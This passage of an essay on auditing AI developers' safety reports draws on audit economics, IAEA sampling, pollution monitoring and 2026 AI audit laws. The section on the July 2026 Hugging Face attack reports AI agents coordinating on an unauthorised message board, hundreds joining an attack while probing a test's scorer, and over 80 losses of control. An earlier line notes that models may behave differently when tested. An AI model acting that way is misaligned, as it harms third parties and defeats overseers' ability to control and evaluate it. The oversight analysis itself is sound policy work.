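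Commitment also simplifies the developer's decision, because the developer only has to believe the announced audit rate, not predict what the agency will want to do. But the agency must still guess how much the developer would gain by lying. A developer that stands to gain $400 million would lie unless the chance of an audit exceeded two thirds.

The agency will find it difficult to keep its promise to audit. If the promise deters false reports, the agency will find none in its nine audits a year, and someone will propose spending the $45 million on something else. A developer that expects the agency to agree to this will lie. The agency therefore needs arrangements that make skipping an audit difficult or at least visible.

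A public lottery is one such arrangement. The agency could publish a numbered list of reports, draw the numbers in front of observers after the filing deadline, and later publish the date it completed each audit. Anyone could then count the audits, and officials could not quietly spare a favoured developer. Brazil's federal government began doing something similar in 2003, choosing municipalities for audit in public draws held alongside the national lottery. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by about 8%.

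The agency would also need a protected budget. Developers could pay a fee with each report into a fund that the agency may spend only on audits, or the agency could hire auditors on multi-year contracts. Once the agency has paid for auditors it can't use for anything else, skipping an audit saves almost nothing. The value of c then falls almost to zero, and so does the share of false reports that the agency would tolerate. Even with a lottery and a protected budget, an audit may not be thorough, because thoroughness depends partly on the auditors' own incentives.

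### A promise of audits in Indonesia

The best experimental evidence on announced audits comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), a study of 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In a randomly selected group of villages, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. To make the threat believable, the audit agency confirmed it by letter and audited one village in each selected subdistrict early, during construction.

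Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what the road cost averaged 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference on a broader measure that includes culverts and retaining walls meets it. Villages that had already had an early audit did no better than those still waiting for one, which suggests that the threat of an audit reduced the gap. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

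Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even though an audit was certain. In the running example's terms, p had risen to 1, but dF was still small. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly faulty paperwork, such as badly kept ledgers or a tender that broke the rules. Such findings rarely prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. The main sanction was embarrassment, since the auditors read out their findings at a public village meeting. The audits appear to have worked best where the village head faced an election within two years and therefore had more to lose.

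Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. An AI developer might similarly move its risky work from the models that auditors test to internal uses that they don't. The experiment compares a 4% chance of an audit with certainty, so it can't show what an agency would achieve by raising the chance from 25% to 37.5%. But its results don't depend on game theory's assumptions about information and motives, because they come from what the villagers actually did.

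### Auditing the reports that bring a benefit

An agency can get more from the same number of audits by using developers' reports to decide whom to audit. Robert Townsend developed this idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a lender can't see how much a borrower's project has earned unless it pays for an inspection. If the lender never inspects, the borrower will always claim it earned too little to repay. Townsend showed that a good contract sets a fixed repayment and has the lender inspect only when the borrower says it can't pay. The lender doesn't need to inspect a borrower that repays in full, because the amount owed doesn't depend on what the project earned. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) later showed that inspecting a random share of the claims of inability to pay is generally cheaper than inspecting them all.

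An AI developer profits from claiming that its model is safe to release. It has little reason to invent a dangerous test result that would delay the release, so the agency can concentrate its audits on reassuring reports. Das and colleagues derive solutions that follow the same logic for welfare claims and loan applications. Claims that bring the applicant little benefit go unaudited, and the audit rate for the others depends on how large the benefit is compared with the penalty.

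Suppose the 24 reports in the running example come from separate developers, and the eight developers whose models had dangerous results all admit it. The agency can then choose its original six audits from only the 16 reassuring reports. If one of the eight filed a false report instead, there would be 17 reassuring reports, so its chance of an audit would be 6/17, or about 35%, and its expected penalty would be about $212 million. That exceeds the $200 million gain, so six audits are enough to deter it.

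But a fixed number of audits is a weaker deterrent when several developers lie at once. If all eight do, the six audits again cover 24 reports, the expected penalty falls to $150 million, and every lie is profitable. Three liars are enough to bring the penalty below $200 million. A developer that expects others to lie therefore has a reason to do the same, even without an agreement. Das and colleagues guard against this by judging an audit policy by the worst equilibrium it allows. The agency could protect itself by promising a probability of audit instead of a number of audits, and keeping enough money in reserve to honour that promise.

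Exempting admissions from audit also creates a loophole, because a developer could confess to a minor problem to avoid an audit that would uncover a serious one. The exemption should therefore cover only admissions that make the developer give up what it would have gained by lying, such as the early release.

### Audits that a developer can count

The lottery works as described if all the year's reports arrive before the draw. If they arrive one at a time, developers can count how many audits the agency has left. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem in 1962. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes his game, in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspectee sees each visit and plans at most one violation.

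If the agency promises to audit exactly one of the three reports a developer files each year, chosen at random with equal probability, the developer can tell the truth until the audit has happened and then lie. This strategy fails only if the agency audits the last report, so the developer has a two-thirds chance of a risk-free lie and an expected gain of $133 million.

In Dresher's solution, the agency often saves its audit for a later report. With the payoffs of the running example, it should audit the first report with a probability of one fifth. If it doesn't, it should audit the second with a probability of one quarter, and if it still has its audit left, it should audit the third. The agency therefore audits the last report 60% of the time. The developer can still expect $80 million, whether it lies in the first report or waits.

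Von Stengel extends the game to several violations of different value, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material by someone building a bomb. Under his assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which matters because the inspector wouldn't know that number. If the inspector can commit to its plan, the inspectee behaves legally as long as inspections remain, but commitment doesn't deter violations once they have run out.

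An annual quota therefore has a flaw that a larger fine can't fix. If the agency announced six audits a year for all eight developers and completed the last in September, no report after that would be audited that year. The agency could avoid this by deciding at random whether to audit each report, with the same probability regardless of earlier audits. At 37.5%, it would average nine audits a year but carry out 12 or more in about one year in seven, so it would need a reserve for those years. Dresher's calculations assume a single opponent that sees every inspection and cares only about its payoff, but a predictable schedule may cause problems even without such an opponent.

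Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, shows this with American air-quality monitors. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, at about half the cost of daily measurement, and published the dates a year in advance. Zou used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been good. The gap also disappeared after a monitor closed, and sites that measured every day showed no six-day pattern.

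Nobody needed to organise this on a large scale, although local governments may have helped. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. The incentive was strong because a county that fails the standard faces costly restrictions on its industry.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern at sites that measured pollution one day in three, where levels were about 9% higher on unmonitored days from 2014 to 2020. Its analysis of the one-in-six sites, which Zou had studied, was inconclusive. The Inspector General's office said the findings did not prove misconduct at any particular site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. It had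 already stopped publishing the monitoring schedule in December 2024.

Keeping dates secret would not remove every opportunity for evasion. The evaluation also found pollution about 4% higher when monitors meant to run every day were off. Local agencies choose when to shut a monitor down for maintenance, and they generally need readings for only 75% of the scheduled times. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors stopped recording on days when local governments forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors that did so in at least 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer could similarly cite maintenance to postpone an audit until an awkward experiment had ended, so a safety agency would need to limit postponements and keep the original logs from the day of the draw.

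## Checking declarations by sample, as nuclear inspectors do

An audit deters a false report only if the auditor can tell that the report is false. The chance of detecting a false report, d, is 0.5 in the running example, and it depends on what the auditors do. They can't read everything behind a safety report, which may rest on hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, similarly can't measure every container of uranium and plutonium. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 led theorists to add bookkeeping and the statistics of measurement error to their models of inspection.

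### Declaring, measuring and balancing

Each facility keeps a ledger of its nuclear material, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors sort similar items into groups, draw a random sample from each group, weigh and measure the sampled items, and compare the results with the declared amounts. If the ledger lists 2 kg of plutonium in a canister that holds only 1 kg, inspectors call this a defect.

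They also check whether the ledger as a whole adds up. The IAEA's safeguards glossary, in its 2022 edition, gives the material balance equation, which in simplified form is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships 780 kg. It should have 120 kg left, but a count finds 112 kg, so 8 kg is missing. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235.

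But the missing 8 kg may be a measurement error. At a plant of this type, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% when it closes the balance, which is 8 kg if the plant handles 800 kg. A false alarm occurs when the statistics indicate a loss but nobody has taken anything. Its probability corresponds to e, the chance that an audit wrongly condemns an honest report. If the IAEA accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise an alarm only when more than about 19 kg seems to be missing, and it will detect a theft of 8 kg only about 9% of the time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would detect the theft about 26% of the time. A thief can therefore leave the ledger accurate and hope that the loss looks like measurement error.

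The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for how soon it wants to detect a diversion. The 2001 edition of its glossary gives the standard goal as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or other treatment. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to make bomb components. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers who proposed the numerical goals in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. An AI agency would have even less basis for setting numerical goals, because physics doesn't determine how many concealed test failures are dangerous.

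### How many records to check

The IAEA calculates its sample size with the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones and β is the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept. The reasoning is short. A given false record escapes a sample of n with probability 1 − n/N, so all D escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

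If 5 of 100 records are false, a random sample of 20 has a 68% chance of including at least one of them. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which would require samples of 5, 13 and 37 records here.

Inspectors don't know how many items a state has falsified, so they work out the smallest number that would serve its purpose. If each canister holds 2 kg of plutonium, a state must empty at least four to obtain 8 kg, and inspectors should measure 44 canisters out of 100 to have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. Safety reports are harder to check because a developer might need to hide only one serious incident, and inspectors would have to read 90 out of 100 records to have the same chance of finding a single false one.

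The formula also assumes that an inspector recognises every false record in the sample. If the inspector recognises each one with probability r, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − r × n/N)^D.

If r is 0.5, inspectors who sample 20 records catch a falsifier about 41% of the time instead of 68%, and they need 74 records instead of 37 for a 90% chance of catching one. If r is 0.3, they have just an 83% chance even if they read all 100 records.

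When inspectors check only a sample of canisters, a state can try to avoid detection by taking a little plutonium from every one. Any sample will then contain a defect, but only a precise instrument will reveal it. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick checks, which show whether a canister is nearly empty, and slower measurements that can detect small losses. A developer could similarly grade every borderline answer a little too leniently. An auditor who read only ten of these transcripts would encounter the problem in all of them but might still consider each grade reasonable.

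In the running example, suppose that a false report rests on 5 falsified records out of 100 and that auditors recognise half of the falsified records they read. They must read 26 records for d to be 0.5 and 55 for it to be 0.8. The expected penalty then rises from $150 million to

0.25 × 0.8 × $1.2 billion = $240 million.

This exceeds the $200 million gain, so honest reporting is more profitable, with the same six audits and the same fine. Auditors who recognised every falsified record would need to read only 27 records. Training auditors or giving them better tools could therefore save about half the reading.

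### Correct records can still be incomplete

Sampling tests whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items are as described, but not whether it is complete. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors focused on material that states had declared. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional protocol, an agreement under which a state supplies more information and gives inspectors wider access. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had one in force. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust, where a few microscopic particles of uranium can reveal work that the state never declared.

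Selective testing makes a developer's submission incomplete. If the developer submits only the cleanest of five test runs, every submitted transcript is genuine, so an auditor could read them all without finding anything wrong. To discover the other four, the auditor would need evidence from outside the submission, such as a log of computer use, a message between researchers or an employee's account.

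### What a developer could declare

Auditors could sample at least four kinds of record, and each has something outside it that they could compare it with.

| Record | What the developer declares | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | Every request, answer and grade in each run | A fresh grading of the sampled answers |
| Training-run logs | Dates, model versions and chips used | Saved copies of the model and the data centre's own job records |
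| Incident tickets | What happened, how serious it was and who closed the case | Automatic alerts, staff messages and complaints from outsiders |
| Compute records | Chips installed and the hours each job used | A physical count, electricity use and suppliers' invoices |

The agency should sample each kind of record separately. If it pooled 100 incident tickets with 100,000 transcripts, a random sample of 200 records would usually contain no tickets.

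A developer that knew which records the auditors had drawn could edit them before handing them over. The IAEA guards against similar tampering with mailbox declarations. The operator of a fuel plant sends data on its receipts, products and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases every day. Inspectors then arrive at random times, with little notice, and compare the plant with what the operator has already declared.

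An AI developer could bind itself in the same way without revealing its records in advance. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one word of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The developer would send the agency each record's fingerprint on the day it created the record. If the lottery later selected the report, the developer would hand over the sampled records and the auditor would recompute their fingerprints. A mismatch would show that somebody had altered the file.

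Cryptographers call this a commitment. It binds the developer to its records but does not commit the agency to any audits. The developer should add a random string to each record before fingerprinting it. Otherwise the agency could guess a short entry, such as "no harmful answers", and test the guess against the fingerprint. The developer can also combine thousands of fingerprints into one, send that each day, and later open a single record without revealing the rest.

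Early commitment prevents later editing, but a developer can still invent a record before it sends the fingerprint. It would have to do so before it knew which results would matter, and keep the invented record consistent with everything else it was committing. The agency could make selective testing harder by requiring developers to register and number each run before it starts. The developer with five runs would then have to explain the four missing results, unless it had left those runs unregistered.

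### Where AI differs from plutonium

Plutonium that leaves one plant must go somewhere, so a shipment should appear in another plant's receipts. Safety reports have no comparable totals to check, so if a developer never opens a ticket for an incident, the omission creates no discrepancy.

Models are also easy to copy. When a state moves 8 kg of plutonium to a secret plant, the declared plant is 8 kg short, but a developer that copies a model to an undeclared server still has the original. An inspector who finds every declared model in place therefore learns nothing about how many copies exist or what staff are doing with them.

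Weighing a canister twice should give nearly the same result, but repeating an AI test can give a different one. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, and an honest developer sends it 100 requests and gets no harmful answers. An auditor who repeated the test would have about a 60% chance of getting two or more. An agency that treated this difference as proof of lying would wrongly accuse many honest developers. To judge a developer's honesty, auditors would do better to examine the original transcripts and settings, and to use new tests only to learn about the model. Fixing the model version and the random settings makes a repeat more exact, though differences between chips can still change an answer, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

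### Counting chips and hours

The nearest substitute for a material balance is compute accounting, which compares the computing capacity a developer has with the uses it declares. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. An inspector can count them and calculate

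unaccounted compute = chips × hours − declared use − idle time.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for only 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips for 12 days, and the agency would have reason to ask about an undeclared training run.

A hidden safety test uses far too little compute for compute accounting to detect. Repeating a test of 100 requests might occupy eight chips for an hour. Even if the monthly balance were accurate to within 0.1%, or 7,200 chip-hours, 900 such tests would fit within the error. Compute accounting therefore suits agreements that restrict the scale of AI training, such as the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose.

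The developer also decides how to label its jobs. If it records a training run as customer service, the hours still add up, just as a nuclear ledger still adds up after someone has emptied a canister. To check the labels, inspectors need to know something about what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues judge that outsiders can't verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that could analyse sensitive information without exposing it. They also assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Completeness is a problem here too, because a count of declared chips doesn't include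 chips that a developer rents elsewhere under another name.

Compute accounting would need timeliness goals, and these might have to become stricter over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between two rival countries whose stock of chips keeps growing. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six months, because it would have far more computing power. Inspections every nine months would therefore be frequent enough at first but too infrequent by the end. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate any country's capabilities. The IAEA's goals face less of this difficulty, because the time needed to turn plutonium into bomb parts doesn't fall so quickly.

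An agency would probably have to combine these methods. Shih and colleagues treat human oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure as complementary means of verification, and note that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others.

### Records that the developer does not control

Evidence from taxation suggests that independent records can matter more than the threat of an audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment conducted with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups.

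Evasion was close to zero for income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported to the authority. For income that only the taxpayer reported, such as self-employment earnings, people concealed about 40%. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more of this income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, because almost all of it was already declared. This evidence suggests that Danes comply mainly because they can't hide most of what they earn, rather than because they are unusually honest. Auditors could measure only the evasion they found, so the true gap may be larger.

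Tax authorities can automatically compare every return with employers' records, but an auditor reading transcripts can't. In the running example, suppose automatic matching covered all 24 reports and exposed one false report in five. The expected penalty for a false report would be 1 × 0.2 × $1.2 billion, or $240 million, the same as if six of the reports were audited and each audit had an 80% chance of exposing a false one.

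Some outside companies hold information about AI developers, as the Danish employer does about its workers. A cloud company knows how many chips a developer rented, and Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. But some of the largest developers own their data centres, and others rent from their own investors. No outsider routinely holds records of internal safety tests, so for those the agency might have to rely on instruments that send it data directly.

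China made a change of this kind to its air monitoring. Local officials, whose careers depended partly on clean air, could alter pollution readings before passing them on. From 2012 the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent their data straight to Beijing. Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared readings from just before and just after each city's switch in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Reported concentrations of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite images showed no matching jump in haze, which suggests that the air had not changed and the old readings had been too low.

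An AI developer's test software could send each result's fingerprint to the agency in the same way, before any manager had seen the score. The developer would still control the machine running the software. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an got into an air-quality monitoring station and stuffed cotton yarn into the intake, so the monitor accurately measured air that the cotton had already filtered. To prevent similar tampering, auditors would have to check which model the software was testing and whether anyone had secretly put a filter in front of it.

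## Who chooses and pays the auditors

An auditor that recognises a falsified record deters falsification only if it reports what it found. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports problems risks losing the client. An auditor can also win clients by being known as lenient. It can be lenient without lying, by running a less demanding test or accepting a weak explanation.

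Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's safety report is false. Let V be the profit it expects from keeping the developer as a client, r the chance that someone later exposes its silence, and L what it would then lose, mainly its licence and its other clients. Silence is profitable when

V > r × L.

If V is $4 million, L is $20 million and r is 0.1, silence costs the auditor an average of $2 million but saves it $4 million. An agency could make silence unprofitable by re-checking more audits, which raises r, or by assigning the auditors itself, which brings V close to zero.

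Bond ratings provide a natural test of how much it matters who pays. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did in those years, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too.

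### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

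The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

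Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. Those auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%.

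These figures imply that auditors concealed roughly 65% of the violations under the old system and about 14% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the new system can't be the whole explanation.

Pollution also fell, averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator usually reserved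 closure and disconnection from electricity for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report.

Each factory in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. An agency that copied only the cheapest part therefore couldn't count on the same result.

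Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and the factory pays a fixed price. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who re-check readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

### AI auditing in 2026

AI developers still choose their auditors under nearly every arrangement that American lawmakers and companies have adopted or proposed. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the governor signalled he would sign it. The bill would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire outside auditors every year, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

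California does not itself require audits. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January and requires these bodies to stay independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

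The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). In the same month, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would review its work from inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

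Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft federal bill based on a policy framework it published in June. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who sees the findings | Can the developer edit them? |
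|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | State officials may read the report; the public gets a summary | It publishes the summary; the lead auditor signs the report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it volunteers | Typically the developer | Depends on what the developer accepts | Depends on the terms of the assessment | It can decline terms it dislikes |
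| White House accord | Developer | No outside payer named | Not specified | A committee of independent directors | No stated safeguard |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Developer, from registered evaluators | Developer, unless public or pooled funds replace its fee | Unredacted risk report, most capable models, answers to questions | The public, through the evaluator's own review | It can protect confidential details |
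| Embedded evaluators | Set by voluntary contract | Set by contract | Set by contract | Set by contract | Set by contract |

Among these, Illinois gives auditors the strongest legal right of access, and the Attorney General can read the full report. Auditors must list their conflicts of interest, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. California's registry is closer to what Gujarat had before the experiment, when auditors needed certificates and could lose them. Those rules did little while factories chose the auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

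Under the accord, a damaging finding might reach only the company's own directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules about who may do the work.

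Anthropic's framework addresses editing most directly. The evaluator would publish its own review, say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and be free to report concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. The draft bill adds a duty to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. It would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could weaken Illinois's audit duty.

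Developers need a chance to correct mistakes in a draft audit report, since an auditor may misread a log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends structured opportunities to correct factual errors, along with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. An agency could enforce this distinction by requiring the auditor to send it the draft, or at least the draft's cryptographic fingerprint, before the developer sees it. If "serious weakness" later became "area for improvement", the agency could ask which factual correction justified the change.

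Even an auditor with no conflict of interest is limited by how much access it has. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current AI audits at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the developer tells them. They write that an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

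### Outside review of the Hugging Face attack

The reviews of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are a useful test because outsiders examined a real failure. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. California law did not require OpenAI to give either group access.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see the effects of the attack on its own systems, but a judgement about motive depends on the agents' messages and reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. Neither Hugging Face's evidence nor a public test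 of the model would have supplied that judgement, and without METR's report readers would have had to take OpenAI's interpretation on trust.

METR called its work a "brief independent investigation". Candour was unusually easy in this case because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could no longer conceal that it had happened. The review also covered only one episode, whereas OpenAI later reported more than 80 losses of control to California's Attorney General. An outside report on one incident can be accurate without showing readers how many others there were.

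Auditors that charge developers no fees can still have conflicts of interest. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse the next request for access. In the inequality above, V would then represent the value of future access instead of future fees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. An agency could protect reviewers by giving them a legal right of access, so that developers could not shut them out after an unwelcome finding.

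### Paying reviewers to find faults

Adversarial review rewards reviewers for the faults they find. *Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, shows why this can work better than hiring one neutral investigator. A strong argument for releasing a model and a strong argument against may cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. An investigator whose reward depends on changing the decision then gains nothing from finding the second argument, so they may stop looking after the first or hide the second. If two investigators are rewarded for opposite outcomes, both have a reason to keep looking. An AI developer already has a strong reason to argue for release, so the agency would need to pay only for the case against.

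Reviewers paid per finding may submit trivial findings or exaggerate them. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws in software, have had this problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had estimated in mid-2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports described a real vulnerability.

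Suppose the agency pays $1 million for each serious fault, and a weak claim costs $5,000 to write and has a 2% chance of acceptance. Submitting it earns the reviewer $15,000 on average. If the reviewer must also pay a $25,000 deposit, which is lost if the agency rejects the claim, the same submission loses $9,500 on average. A claim with a 60% chance of acceptance would still earn $585,000 on average. But the deposit would keep out some researchers who have good evidence and little money, unless the agency waived it for those with a good record.

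A deposit also requires someone to judge the claims. A program's maintainer can often reproduce a crash, but there may be no agreed way to decide whether a model's partial answer about a virus is a serious danger. Reviewers could therefore exaggerate the importance of a genuine finding more easily than invent one.

The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for matching the engineers' readings, not for reporting bad news. But its formula averaged the differences, so an auditor could offset a reading that was too low for one pollutant with one that was too high for another. An AI agency could avoid this by comparing findings one by one, but only where a second auditor could repeat the work. It might pay auditors for finding faults when the question is open, such as whether a developer had overlooked a way around its safeguards, and for accuracy when they count or grade transcripts.

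### Can developers pay without choosing?

Supporters of private auditing argue that a government body could not do the work quickly or well enough. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman propose that governments decide which outcomes matter and license competing organizations to verify them. The verifiers would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke their licences if they lost their independence or their methods became obsolete. Freedman heads Fathom, which sponsored SB 813.

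A shortage of auditors is a serious concern. Business groups told California's legislature that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". Fees from developers could attract firms into the industry, fund salaries that a public agency might struggle to match, and pay for far more audits. If developers in the running example had to pay for an audit of every report, the audit probability p would rise from 0.25 to 1.

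That might deter lying even if many auditors were biased. Suppose auditors would recognise half of the false reports but, like those under Gujarat's old system, concealed 65% of what they found. The detection probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.175, and the expected penalty would be

1 × 0.175 × $1.2 billion = $210 million.

This is just above the $200 million gain. But the calculation assumes that auditors are as likely to conceal important findings as minor ones, and a developer would press them hardest to conceal findings that could delay a release. If auditors concealed 70%, the expected penalty would be only $180 million. At the reformed system's 14% concealment rate, it would be about $516 million.

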